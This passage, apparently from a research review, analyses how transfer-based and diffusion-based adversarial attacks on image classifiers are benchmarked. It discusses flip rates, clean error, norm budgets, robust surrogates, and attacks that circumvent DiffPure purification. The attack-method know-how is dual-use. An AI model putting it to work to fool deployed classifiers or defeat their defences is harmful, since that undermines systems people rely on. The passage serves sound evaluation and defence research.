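(a − c) / (1 − c)

and equals this value if the attack corrects no errors. For ACA's images on the adversarially trained ResNet that Collins and colleagues tested, a is 49.8% and c is 3.0%, so the flip rate is at least 48.2%. The choice of formula hardly matters there. It matters a great deal for a defended network that makes many errors without any attack.

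### An adversarially trained victim in TransferAttack

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents TransferAttack, a benchmark that runs more than a hundred transfer attacks on the 1,000 competition photographs. Most of the attacks use a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and may change each pixel value by up to 16/255, four times the RobustBench limit for ImageNet. Even a norm-bounded success in this benchmark therefore doesn't necessarily contradict a published robust accuracy. The benchmark's formal definition of an adversarial example requires the victim to label the original correctly, but its formula for success omits this condition and so gives the error rate.

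One of the benchmark's victim models, AT, comes from a 2020 paper on fast adversarial training. Under I-FGSM, which is PGD without the random start, AT has an error rate of 39.7%, compared with 17.7% for an undefended Inception-v3 and 7.5% for an undefended vision transformer. Taken at face value, these figures mean that adversarial training has made the network about five times as easy to fool as the transformer.

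A high clean error is a much more likely explanation. Of the 27 gradient-based attacks in the benchmark, 16 have success rates between 39.7% and 42.0% on AT, although their rates on VGG-16, an undefended network, range from 36.5% to 74.2%. The narrow range on AT is what one would expect if AT mislabels nearly 40% of the photographs without any attack.

Wang and colleagues don't report AT's clean error, but it is probably no higher than 38.4%, the lowest error rate for any untargeted attack on AT. That rate is from ADA, which trains a neural network to generate the perturbations. The clean error could be higher only if ADA corrected more of AT's errors than it caused. The last column below uses 38.4% as the clean error, and every figure in it would be higher if the clean error were lower.

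| Attack | Inception-v3, undefended: error rate | AT: error rate | AT: flip rate if clean error is 38.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | 75.9% | 38.4% | 0% |
| I-FGSM | 17.7% | 39.7% | 2.1% |
| DiffAttack (Chen et al.) | 47.1% | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| GRA, which averages gradients over nearby pictures | 81.9% | 49.7% | 18.3% |
| OPS, which averages over many random transformations | 98.7% | 60.9% | 36.5% |
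| DRA, which first fine-tunes the surrogate | 95.0% | 70.8% | 52.6% |

The error rate overstates each attack's effect on AT and makes the attacks look more alike than they are. GRA's error rate is only a quarter higher than I-FGSM's, but its estimated flip rate is almost nine times as high. That ratio is sensitive to the clean error. With a clean error of 35%, the flip rates would be about 7% for I-FGSM and 23% for GRA, so the flip-rate column is only a rough guide.

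DiffAttack (Chen et al.) is the only diffusion attack in the benchmark. AT appears to have resisted most of the images that fooled the undefended Inception-v3, even though DiffAttack's almost equal error rates on the two models look like another failure of adversarial training against diffusion-generated images. I-FGSM's 17.7% error rate on Inception-v3 puts a similar ceiling on that model's clean error, so DiffAttack's flip rate there is at least about 36%, three times the estimate for AT.

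The same correction reverses a comparison between defences. Under DiffAttack, AT has a flip rate of about 12% and the 2018 ResNet at least 33%, although AT has the higher error rate, at 45.7% against 35.3% for the ResNet in Collins and colleagues' tests. The flip rates would be equal only if AT's clean error were below about 19%, which is unlikely because so many weak attacks have error rates around 40% on it. The two studies may have prepared the photographs differently, so the sizes of these rates are less certain than their order.

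Wang and colleagues don't say whether they held DiffAttack to the 16/255 limit. Its success rates on the ResNet-50 surrogate and on Inception-v3 (92.3% and 47.1%) nearly match the rates Collins and colleagues got with default settings (92.5% and 47.1%), which suggests that Wang and colleagues didn't apply the limit. Either way, GRA, OPS and DRA all fooled AT more often, so the results on AT don't support the idea that an attack has to exceed the norm limit to transfer to a defended network.

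The benchmark also includes targeted attacks, which are meant to produce one chosen wrong class. A photograph that AT already mislabels rarely counts as a success for these attacks, because AT would have to give it the chosen class by accident. L2T, an attack that learns which transformations to average over, has an untargeted error rate of 48.6% on AT and 95.1% on VGG-16. Its targeted success rate is 0.2% on AT and 80.5% on VGG-16. Hitting a chosen class is harder, but that alone can't explain the low rate on AT, since the attack still usually works on VGG-16. Adversarial training protected against L2T much more than the untargeted error rate suggests.

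Of the other targeted attacks, only OPS scores above 0.3% on AT. It reaches 45.2% there but only 19.7% on VGG-16. It is strange for an attack to succeed more often on a defended model than on VGG-16, so the OPS figures for the defended models may include ordinary errors.

### Errors with the steering switched off

The flip rate can only be calculated when there is an original photograph. NatADiff generates its images from noise, so there is no f(x) to compare with. Even for an edited photograph, comparing with f(x) doesn't separate the attack's effect from changes the diffusion model makes by itself. Encoding a photograph, partly noising it and denoising it can smooth textures and garble small details even without an attack.

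A regeneration baseline measures this effect as the victim model's error on images that the same diffusion model reproduces or generates without adversarial steering. For an edited image, the evaluator runs the whole procedure but never adjusts the latent towards an error. For an image generated from noise, the evaluator keeps the prompt, starting noise and number of steps the same but omits the classifier's gradient.

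Suppose a victim model mislabels 5% of the original photographs, 30% of the regenerated ones and 50% of the attacked ones. The attack seems to have added 45 percentage points of error if we compare with the originals, but only 20 if we compare with the regenerated images. The other 25 points appear with regeneration alone, and may still include real mistakes. A classifier that fails on a slightly smoothed tiger has a weakness, much as the networks that failed in fog did, but it can be found without an attack.

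Kollovieh and colleagues report such a baseline for the pictures that ScoreAG generates from noise. When the steering strength s_y is zero, an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier is almost as accurate on these pictures as on real photographs. Its accuracy drops substantially at s_y = 0.125 and is below random guessing at 1.0. Among the pictures chosen for the human study, the classifier correctly labelled 98% of the real photographs and 94% of the unsteered pictures, a difference of two pictures in 50. Most of ScoreAG's errors in this setting therefore come from the steering rather than the diffusion model. However, the baseline can't be used to detect changed labels.

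This reassuring result may not carry over to ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the generator has only ten broad classes to draw, at very low resolution. NatADiff prompts Stable Diffusion with only the name of one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the machine, so if Stable Diffusion drew the wrong crane and the classifier labelled it correctly, the image would count as a successful attack.

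The tables in Collins and colleagues' paper don't include results with the steering switched off, but the results for AdvDiff's guidance allow an estimate. This guidance changes a generated picture almost invisibly, and PGD's small perturbations added less than five percentage points of error on every classifier except the surrogate. Yet when the guidance targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, the pictures had error rates of 26% to 40% on those classifiers. Most of these errors therefore probably come from the generated pictures themselves.

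If that reading is right, the adversarially trained ResNet would mislabel about a third of Stable Diffusion's pictures without any attack, and perhaps half of NatADiff's 65.3% success rate on this network would remain without the steering. The estimate is indirect. A small change could transfer better from a generated picture than from a photograph, and NatADiff samples its pictures somewhat differently.

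An experiment on guidance strength supports the same conclusion. Collins and colleagues generated 50 NatADiff pictures at each of several values of s, the weight on the surrogate's gradient. With ViT-H as the surrogate and s = 20, ViT-H mislabelled 30% of the pictures, and the other eight classifiers mislabelled 24% to 34%. The surrogate's error rate was within the range of the others' rates, even though only its gradient was used, so that gradient probably had very little effect. At s = 200, the error rate was 86% on ViT-H and 70% to 82% on the others.

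The setting s = 20 is not a proper baseline, because the prompt still combined the true and wrong classes and the paper's list of settings allows retries with stronger guidance.

For edited photographs, the closest evidence comes from DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to a picture and then denoises it with a diffusion model. PGD images made on the ResNet-50 hardly affect the other eight classifiers, so they can stand in for ordinary photographs. After DiffPure, the error on these images rose by 11 to 19 points on each of the eight, and from 4.9% to 23.3% on the adversarially trained ResNet. DiffPure differs from ACA and DiffAttack (Chen et al.), so subtracting these points from those attacks' success rates would not be valid, but passing a picture through a diffusion model can clearly increase classifier error.

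### The same attack from different surrogates

If an attack causes errors by damaging the image, its error rate should depend little on which surrogate supplied the gradients. Collins and colleagues ran every attack from three surrogates, so we can partly test this. The table gives error rates in per cent on the undefended ResNet-152 and the adversarially trained ResNet.

| Attack | ResNet-152, from ResNet-50 | ResNet-152, from Inception-v3 | ResNet-152, from ViT-H | Defended ResNet, from ResNet-50 | Defended ResNet, from Inception-v3 | Defended ResNet, from ViT-H |
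|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 37.3 | 23.1 | 14.8 | 28.2 | 29.0 | 15.4 |
| DiffAttack (Chen et al.) | 52.5 | 23.7 | 17.2 | 35.3 | 30.0 | 18.9 |
| ACA | 52.7 | 48.2 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 54.2 | 49.1 |
| AdvDiff's guidance, random wrong class | 32.1 | 34.5 | 33.4 | 31.4 | 35.6 | 34.4 |
| NatADiff, closest wrong class | 72.1 | 65.7 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 70.1 | 64.9 |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 56.5 | 49.4 | 68.4 | 55.3 | 57.3 | 71.3 |

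DiffAttack works best on ResNet-152 when the surrogate is ResNet-50, a smaller network of the same family. Its success rate falls by about two-thirds when the surrogate is ViT-H, which is good evidence that the attack does more than damage images. If steering doesn't correct more errors than it causes, the error rate from editing alone would be no higher than the lowest of the three rates. That rate is 17.2% on ResNet-152, so at least 35 of the 52.5 percentage points depend on the surrogate.

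For ACA the same reasoning gives a ceiling of 48.1%, which rules out very little. Its success on ResNet-152 varies by less than five points across the three surrogates, so much of its effect on other classifiers seems not to depend on the surrogate. The surrogate's gradient does have some effect, because ResNet-50 mislabels 78.8% of the images made with its own gradients, compared with 50.9% and 50.5% of those made on the other two surrogates. ACA may alter photographs so heavily that any classifier would mislabel about half of the results. That would fit Fazlija and colleagues' description of ACA's pictures as only vaguely resembling the originals.

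Another explanation is that the classifiers share weaknesses, which ACA finds whichever surrogate guides it. Classifiers certainly do share some weaknesses. Collins and colleagues cite earlier work on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that several classifiers mislabel. An attack that makes large changes to a picture's content might reach such weaknesses with any surrogate, while one that stays close to the photograph finds errors specific to its surrogate. NatADiff's rates with the closest wrong class are also fairly stable across surrogates, and Collins and colleagues designed it to exploit misleading cues that classifiers share.

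Running ACA without the steering would help to separate the two readings. If its pictures still produced an error of 40% or more, the editing would explain most of the transfer. If the error fell to near the 2.9% that ResNet-152 makes on the original photographs, the direction of the steered edit, or at least its size, would have to matter. A second control could move the latent just as far in a random direction. An error near 48% would then suggest that the edits damage the images, while a low error would suggest that the attack exploits weaknesses found using the surrogate's gradient.

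### Artefacts in NatADiff's highest average

With ResNet-50 or Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NatADiff does worse when aiming for a random wrong class than for the closest one. With ViT-H, shown in the last row of the table, it does better with a random class, and its average of 73.2% over all nine classifiers is the highest in the comparison.

Collins and colleagues attribute this to damaged pictures. They suggest that ViT-H separates unrelated classes so well that the diffusion model has difficulty generating a plausible picture of one class that ViT-H labels as the other. For ViT-H, the program starts with twice the guidance strength it uses for the other two surrogates, and raises it in larger steps when an attempt fails. The resulting pictures contain artefacts, which they say inflate the success rate. The pictures also have a much worse FID, 88.0 compared with 53.9 when NatADiff attacks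 ViT-H through the closest class.

The 71.3% success rate on the adversarially trained ResNet is therefore poor evidence against adversarial training, although it is the highest rate on that network in the comparison. An error on an image with artefacts can still be a failure of the network, since people may still recognise the object. But Collins and colleagues don't separate the recognisable pictures from the others.

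Collins and colleagues write that the degradation occurs only with ViT-H and random targets, but the guidance experiment suggests a more gradual problem. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, raising the guidance strength s from 20 to 200 increased the average error over the nine classifiers from 33.6% to 66.9%, and FID rose from 233.5 to 319.0. Both FID values are very high partly because each set had only 50 pictures. Collins and colleagues interpret the rise in FID as a loss of variety. This is plausible because another quality score, which falls when pictures look unclear, hardly changed. Without human labels, nobody can say how many of the extra successes at higher strengths came from worse pictures.

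### Pictures that change class

An image can also be sharp and natural but show the wrong object, as some NatADiff images do when μ, the weight on the mixed prompt, is high. Others show both classes. If an image contains both a tiger and a roll of toilet paper, "toilet paper" is a defensible label, though it is usually counted as an error.

Collins and colleagues checked their main setting, μ = 0.2, with a small human study. They showed 22 people 60 randomly selected pictures and asked whether each contained the true class, the wrong class or neither. People saw the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%.

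These figures allow a rough correction. Suppose 9% of NatADiff's pictures have lost their true class and all of them are counted as successes. On the adversarially trained ResNet, 65.3 of every 100 pictures count as successes. Removing the 9 invalid pictures leaves 56.3 successes among 91 valid pictures, or about 62%. The correction is larger for classifiers that are harder to fool. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and random wrong classes, the rate on ViT-H falls from 36.8% to about 31%.

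The true share of changed labels could be higher than 9%. The study covered only 148 easily recognised classes, because untrained people often can't tell apart ImageNet's finer categories, such as dog breeds. NatADiff's closest-class setting is most likely to swap one class for another unnoticed in those finer categories. The question also named the true class, which may have encouraged people to see it. When Kollovieh and colleagues had raters pick a class from a list, the vote missed the intended class for 30% of ScoreAG's steered pictures. The two studies' pictures and methods differ too much for these figures to show which attack preserves labels better.

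Changed labels are especially misleading in a transfer test because they affect all victim models equally. If a picture that should show a tiger shows only toilet paper, every accurate classifier will label it "toilet paper", including one that no adversarial example could fool. The result looks like perfect transfer, and adversarial training can't prevent it.

NatADiff's increased transfer at higher μ fits this pattern, because the rise was nearly the same for every victim. Between μ = 0 and μ = 0.5, the error grew by 17 to 21 points on each of the eight classifiers other than the surrogate, including 19.3 points on the adversarially trained ResNet and 20.5 on the undefended ResNet-152. Shared misleading cues could also produce such an even rise, and Collins and colleagues ran their human study only at μ = 0.2. The image-quality score FID wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it improved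 from 67.7 to 61.7 over the same range, even as more pictures showed the wrong object.

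## How the choice of victim, surrogate and budget changes a transfer benchmark

Norm-bounded attacks avoid much of this problem when the bound is small. They also let a researcher vary the victim, the surrogate or the budget ε while keeping everything else the same. In such experiments, changing any one of the three can shift the transfer success rate by tens of percentage points, often more than using a better attack method does.

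### Early common tests

By 2023 researchers had published dozens of transfer attacks, often tested on a few victims and compared with simple baselines. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced TA-Bench, a benchmark that compared more than 30 of them in a common setup. Most attacks ran for 100 steps with a budget of ε = 8/255, and all used the same 5,000 ImageNet images, which every victim classified correctly before the attack. Ten networks of different designs each served as the surrogate.

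Some well-regarded attacks lost their advantage when combined with a stronger baseline attack. A plain iterative attack left the victims' average accuracy at 91.6%, and adding NAA, which disrupts a surrogate's internal features, lowered it to 72.7%. When Li, Guo and colleagues replaced the plain attack with a stronger one that uses momentum and randomly alters the input at each step, accuracy was 42.6% with NAA and 42.4% without it.

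In other cases the advantage came from extra computation. The VT attack computes 20 gradients per step on noisy copies of the picture, while an ordinary attack computes one. A simple attack that averaged the same number of gradients over noisy copies did slightly better than VT.

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) covered 30 transfer attacks and 29 query attacks in 14,950 evaluations. It built every transfer attack from the same four parts: altering the input, computing a gradient, choosing a direction and taking a step. Two attacks therefore differ only in the parts their inventors changed. Among untargeted attacks with an improved optimiser, PGN did best under the L∞ norm and VT did best under L2, so the choice of norm can change which attack does best. Zheng and colleagues also found that attacks aiming for semantically meaningful changes generally need a larger norm budget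 to stay effective, which matters for any comparison with diffusion attacks.

These benchmarks all assume a norm bound. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents TAA-Bench, a smaller framework of ten attacks that assumes one too. The benchmarks also concentrate on victims without adversarial training. Only three of the 17 ImageNet victims that BlackboxBench used for transfer had been adversarially trained.

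### Ordinary and adversarially trained victims

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested 13 attacks on defences from the RobustBench leaderboard, using the leaderboard's ImageNet limit of ε = 4/255 and 5,000 of its test images. Nine are transfer attacks. The other four query the victim, and two of those also use surrogates. Some experiments added a fourteenth attack, SGM. None of the attacks uses a diffusion model. The closest is TREMBA, which searches the latent space of another kind of generator but keeps its changes within ε.

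LGV was the strongest of the nine transfer attacks on an ordinary victim. It trains the surrogate for five more epochs at a high learning rate, saving 40 versions of the network, and uses all of them to make the adversarial image. LGV changed the label of 87.39% of pictures on an ordinary ResNet-50, but only 2.17% on a ResNet-18 that Salman and colleagues adversarially trained in 2020.

The two victims differ in size as well as training. Another comparison in the same paper avoids this problem by using a ResNet-50 for both the ordinary and the adversarially trained victim. LGV's success rate falls from 90.11% on the ordinary network to 1.33% on the adversarially trained one (2.92% in another table), so adversarial training accounts for nearly all of the drop.

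The defended ResNet-50 has a robust accuracy of about 35%, some 25 points below the ImageNet leader, but it still stopped almost every transferred image at this budget. AutoAttack, a white-box attack, succeeded on 43.84% of pictures, so the network had many errors inside the norm ball that the transfer attacks did not find.

Stronger defences lowered the rates further. Djilani and colleagues tested nine defended networks, including four that Liu and colleagues trained with extensive pretraining and data augmentation. On those four, no transfer attack changed more than 1.14% of the labels, while AutoAttack succeeded on 26% to 28% of pictures. Within this group, larger networks were no harder to fool by transfer than smaller ones.

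The ranking of the defences also depends on whether the attacker uses AutoAttack or transfer. One defence mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one, and AutoAttack succeeded less often on it than on any other victim in the study. But simple transfer attacks succeeded more often on it than on the small ResNet-18, which had the lowest robust accuracy of the nine victims. PGD with momentum, for example, had a success rate of 2.03% on the mixture and 1.28% on the ResNet-18. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary half of the mixture shares weaknesses with the ordinary surrogate, which is plausible but untested.

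### Ordinary and robust surrogates

An attacker who expects a defended victim can use a defended surrogate. To test this, Djilani and colleagues replaced an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 with an adversarially trained network of the same design. They also added a robust Swin-B for the two query attacks that use several surrogates. The attacks' average success rate on four defended victims rose by 6.49 percentage points, from about 1.5% to 8%, but their success rate on an ordinary ResNet-50 fell by 35.19 points.

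Changing the surrogate also changed the ranking of the attacks. The table gives percentage success rates for six of the transfer attacks. MI-FGSM is an iterative attack with momentum. DI-FGSM also resizes and pads the input at random, TI-FGSM smooths the gradient, and Admix blends in parts of other images. GHOST randomly alters connections inside the surrogate.

| Attack | Ordinary surrogate, ordinary ResNet-50 | Ordinary surrogate, robust ResNet-18 | Robust surrogate, robust ResNet-18 | Ordinary surrogate, robust Swin-L | Robust surrogate, robust Swin-L |
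|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 87.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| DI-FGSM | 66.0 | 1.5 | 13.8 | 0.9 | 8.7 |
| Admix | 64.8 | 1.9 | 14.4 | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 51.6 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 0.5 | 8.9 |
| GHOST | 49.4 | 1.1 | 14.2 | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| TI-FGSM | 41.5 | 2.0 | 12.4 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

LGV goes from first place to last because its extra training destroys the surrogate's robustness. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of LGV's saved networks to 0%, compared with about 52% for GHOST's altered versions of the same surrogate. LGV was therefore no longer using a robust surrogate to craft its attacks, which also explains why it still fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 81.3% of pictures.

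In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of training from that of architecture. They took four architectures (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B), each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and attacked 500 competition photographs at ε = 4/255.

Attacks transferred poorly between an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust ResNet-50, despite their shared design. PGD images made on the ordinary network fooled the robust one on 0.4% of pictures, and images made on the robust network fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%. The best of seven attacks reached only 2.2% in the first direction and 6.4% in the second. The robust network could still be fooled, since white-box PGD succeeded on 32.2% of the same pictures.

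Wang, Zheng and colleagues allow for such differences between victims by dividing the transfer success rate by the victim's white-box rate. For the two ResNet-50s this gives 0.4/32.2, or about 1%. PGD images from a robust Swin-B fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 7.0% of pictures, which gives 7.0/32.2, or about 22%. Here, similar training helped transfer much more than a shared architecture did.

A likely reason is that robust networks are sensitive to the same parts of an image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues mapped which pixel values affected each classifier's loss, and in which direction. The maps overlapped among robust networks but hardly at all among ordinary ones. Djilani and colleagues found that the gradients of robust victims resembled those of robust surrogates more than those of ordinary surrogates.

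The phrase "One Breach Exposes the Family" in the 2026 paper's title is too strong for these classifiers. PGD images made against one robust network fooled another only 5.8% of the time on average. The paper's results on purification defences are much more alarming.

Whether a robust surrogate helps against ordinary victims is less clear. In *RobustBlack*, at 4/255, it made the attack weaker. But at 16/255, Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that PGD images from a robust Swin-B fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for images from an ordinary ResNet-50. In TA-Bench, at 8/255, the result depended on the optimiser. With the plain iterative attack, victims' accuracy was 47.5% on images from the adversarially trained surrogate and 87.8% on images from the ordinary ResNet-50. With the stronger optimiser, the ordinary surrogate was more effective, reducing accuracy to 35.7%,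 compared with 43.0% for the adversarially trained one.

### Large and small norm budgets

Many transfer papers use a perturbation budget of ε = 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran the same attacks at that budget and at 4/255, with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. OPS was the best attack at both budgets, but its average success rate on three other ordinary networks was 71.9% at 16/255 and 14.3% at 4/255. Its success rate on the surrogate itself fell only from 99.8% to 96.4%.

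The budget also determines how much a specialised attack seems to gain over PGD. In the table below, the rows for robust networks show averages over all 12 pairings of a surrogate with a victim of a different design.

| Surrogate and victims | ε | PGD | OPS | Lead of OPS in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 to ordinary networks | 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% | 65.7 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 to ordinary networks | 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% | 11.5 |
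| Robust networks to robust networks | 16/255 | 37.2% | 48.5% | 11.3 |
| Robust networks to robust networks | 4/255 | 5.8% | 5.9% | 0.1 |

OPS would look like a huge advance if a paper reported only the first row, and no better than PGD if it reported only the last.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues worry that a high rate at 16/255 may come from damage to the picture, which would make any network err, rather than from a weakness that the networks share. They propose four stricter tests:

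- An untargeted attack at 4/255, their main test, leaves less room for visible damage.
- A targeted attack at 16/255 would rarely succeed through general damage alone.
- An attack between an ordinary and a robust network of the same design shows whether a shared architecture is enough for transfer.
- Using only the clean-correct subset keeps existing errors out of the count.

The first test can't fully separate damage to the pictures from a weakness the networks share. A smaller budget weakens every attack, including one that exploits a shared weakness, so the fall from 71.9% to 14.3% fits both explanations. The study includes neither random noise of the same size nor human labels for the attacked pictures, both of which would have been useful controls.

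*RobustBlack* offers somewhat better grounds for suspicion. One of its attacks computes a single pattern and adds it to every picture. On an ordinary ResNet-50, this pattern changed 8.9% of labels at a budget of 4/255 and 70.8% at 16/255. A pattern that doesn't depend on the picture can evidently change most labels at the larger budget, although it still comes from a surrogate and isn't random.

Targeted attacks give clearer evidence, provided they work on the surrogate. PGD produced the chosen label for 99.4% of pictures on the surrogate and for none on the other networks, so its errors were specific to the surrogate. OPS reached 100% on the surrogate and 11.7% on the other networks, which is hard to explain by damage alone. The test is largely uninformative for some of the other attacks. AWT, for example, produced the chosen label for only 13.6% of pictures on its own surrogate, so little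 could transfer.

Adversarial training still helps at a larger budget. At 16/255, LGV changed 99.7% of labels on the ordinary ResNet-50 and 15.2% on the robust one. Djilani and colleagues also gave the attacks up to five times as many steps at this budget, but LGV's rate on the robust network rose only to 16.4%.

### Comparing diffusion attacks without a shared ε

A researcher can run PGD and OPS at the same perturbation budget ε and attribute any difference in transfer to the method. Most diffusion attacks have no ε, so if one transfers better than PGD at 4/255, the reason may be the diffusion model, the larger change to the picture, or both.

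Quadrupling ε raised the transfer rate of OPS by almost 58 points, nearly as much as NatADiff's lead of about 60 points over PGD on the adversarially trained ResNet. The OPS result doesn't show that budget explains this lead, because the victims differ. But Collins and colleagues measured the lead with every attack at its default settings, so their test doesn't show how much of it is due to diffusion. PGD is also a weak baseline, since it transferred worst of the seven attacks that Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran from an ordinary surrogate.

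Published transfer figures are hard to compare, even for two closely related victims. In Jiang and colleagues' test, diffusion attacks fooled ViT-B-CvSt on up to 51.1% of pictures. *RobustBlack* includes a smaller vision transformer with a convolutional front end, apparently from the same 2023 study. The best transfer attack on that model had a success rate of 1.7% at a budget of 4/255 and about 10% at 16/255. The gap between the two tests can't be attributed to diffusion alone, because the surrogates, pictures and counting rules also differ. A simple colour attack with no diffusion model also reached 38.9% on ViT-B-CvSt, so leaving the norm ball may matter more than how an attack leaves it.

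Diffusion attacks could also succeed against strong defences more often than the published figures show, if a robust surrogate helps them as it helped most of the attacks in *RobustBlack*. In the diffusion papers, Collins and colleagues used only ordinary surrogates, as did Jiang and colleagues for ViT-B-CvSt.

Giving PGD a budget equal to the pixel norm measured on the finished diffusion images would not make the comparison fair. An edit that moves an object's edge by a few pixels may change some values from nearly black to nearly white, and a PGD attack with that L∞ budget could change every pixel in the image by the same amount.

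A perceptual distance such as LPIPS is a better candidate for a common budget. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used it to include DiffBreak, which limits LPIPS instead of the pixel norm, in their purification experiments. They measured the LPIPS of their own images at ε = 4/255 and gave DiffBreak the same limit, 0.0258. Diffusion attacks on classifiers usually make much larger changes, averaging about 0.14 for DiffAttack (Chen et al.) and 0.38 for ACA, although values from different versions of LPIPS aren't strictly comparable.

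Perturbations with equal LPIPS scores may not be equally visible, since the automatic scores in SCOOTER matched human ratings poorly. LPIPS is computed with a neural network, so an attack that optimises it directly, as IDATA does, can lower the score without making the perturbation less noticeable. LPIPS also needs an original image to compare against, which NatADiff's images don't have.

Human ratings avoid the last problem, because people can judge whether a single picture looks altered, and they measure visibility directly. But they are slow and expensive. SCOOTER needed 346 people to rate six attacks at one strength each, and matching the attacks for visibility would require rating each one at several strengths. The raters would also have to label each picture, and their ratings depend on how alert the instructions make them.

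Computation is easier to measure. A limit on queries to the victim can't distinguish between transfer attacks, because they make none, but a limit on computation can. *RobustBlack* counts calls to a model per picture: 10 for MI-FGSM, 150 for Admix and about 4,000 for TREMBA. TA-Bench's result for VT shows why such counts matter. However, the count for LGV omits its five epochs of extra training, and anyone counting for a diffusion attack would have to decide whether to include the enormous amount of computation used to train the diffusion model. Measuring time per picture instead would make the results depend on the graphics card.

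The more serious fault of a compute budget is that it limits the attacker's effort but not how much the image changes. Pasting a roll of toilet paper over a tiger takes almost no computation and would fool every classifier. Extra computation also does little for an attack already confined to a small ball, as the extra steps in *RobustBlack* showed, so giving PGD and a diffusion attack equal computation would not make the comparison fair.

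A fairer comparison would run each attack at several strengths, with the same surrogates and victims, and discard any picture that people no longer label as the original class. It would then plot transfer success against human ratings of how visible the change is, and report LPIPS and computing time as well. If the diffusion attack did better at every level of visibility, its advantage would not be due to a larger visible change. If the curves crossed, the better attack would depend on how visible a change the threat model allows.

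## Defences that clean images with a diffusion model

Purification cleans each image before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged. The best-known purifiers are diffusion models, so an image made by another diffusion model is hard for them to clean. Their published scores against ordinary norm-bounded attacks were also far too high, because the first attacks on them were weak.

### How DiffPure works

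Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which has three steps.

1. Add random noise to the input picture, up to a chosen level t* on a scale from 0 (no noise) to 1 (pure noise).
2. Remove the noise with a pretrained diffusion model, using a sampler that adds a little fresh randomness at each step.
3. Give the cleaned picture to an ordinary classifier.

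At t* = 0.1, the main setting for CIFAR-10, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness steps. An attack at ε = 8/255 changes no value by more than eight steps, so the noise should obscure the perturbation.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding more noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker changed the images, and DiffPure needs no training on attacked images, so researchers hoped it would stop attacks of any kind.

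The theorem is weaker than that because it doesn't show how close the two distributions are at t*. A defender can't simply raise t*, because enough noise also erases the object. A second theorem gives an upper bound on the L2 distance between the cleaned image and the original. This bound is the full size of the attacker's change plus two terms that grow with t*, so it doesn't guarantee that purification removes any of the change.

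DiffPure's first results were still impressive. Against AutoAttack at L∞ 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 behind DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy, 5.44 points more than the best adversarially trained network of that design without extra training data. DiffPure also seemed to work against attacks that aren't bounded by a pixel norm. Under StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values, a ResNet-50 behind DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy, while networks trained against L∞ and L2 attacks kept 4.8% and 7.8%.

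### Why diffusion-generated images can pass through

An image from a diffusion attack has already been denoised, so the changes that survive tend to be shapes, textures and colours that a diffusion model is likely to generate. The defender keeps the noise level t* low to preserve the object, which also preserves an altered outline or a recoloured background. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure can't defend against colour-related corruptions.

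Collins and colleagues tested this by putting DiffPure in front of their victim classifiers, which included the adversarially trained ResNet and Inception networks from 2018. Averaged over the classifiers, ACA's success rate was 52.9% without DiffPure and 57.3% with it.

The rate rose because DiffPure causes errors of its own, which amounted to 11 to 19 points on the PGD images discussed earlier. If it caused errors at a similar rate on the ACA images that the classifiers still got right, it would have added roughly five to ten points. The actual rise was 4.4 points, so DiffPure may have reversed a few of ACA's successes, but not many.

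Some of those successes may be impossible for any purifier to undo, because when ACA has replaced the original object, a good purifier should keep the new one.

### Gradients through the purifier

ACA's results don't contradict DiffPure's score against norm-bounded attacks, because ACA has no pixel-norm limit. That score fell for a different reason. To attack DiffPure with full access, PGD needs the gradient of the loss through every denoising step as well as the classifier. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) lists the obstacles as vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use, and the purifier's randomness.

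Early evaluations avoided the memory problem by approximating the gradient. One approximation, BPDA, runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation. This method needs little memory and is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

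Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, removed the same amount of noise in fewer steps to trace the gradient directly through the shorter chain. They also averaged the gradient over 20 random purifications (expectation over transformation) so that the attack didn't depend on one draw of the noise. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.38% under PGD with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the shorter chain. GDMP, a purifier that also pulls its output towards the input picture, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. AutoAttack was the weaker test, leaving DiffPure with 63.60%.

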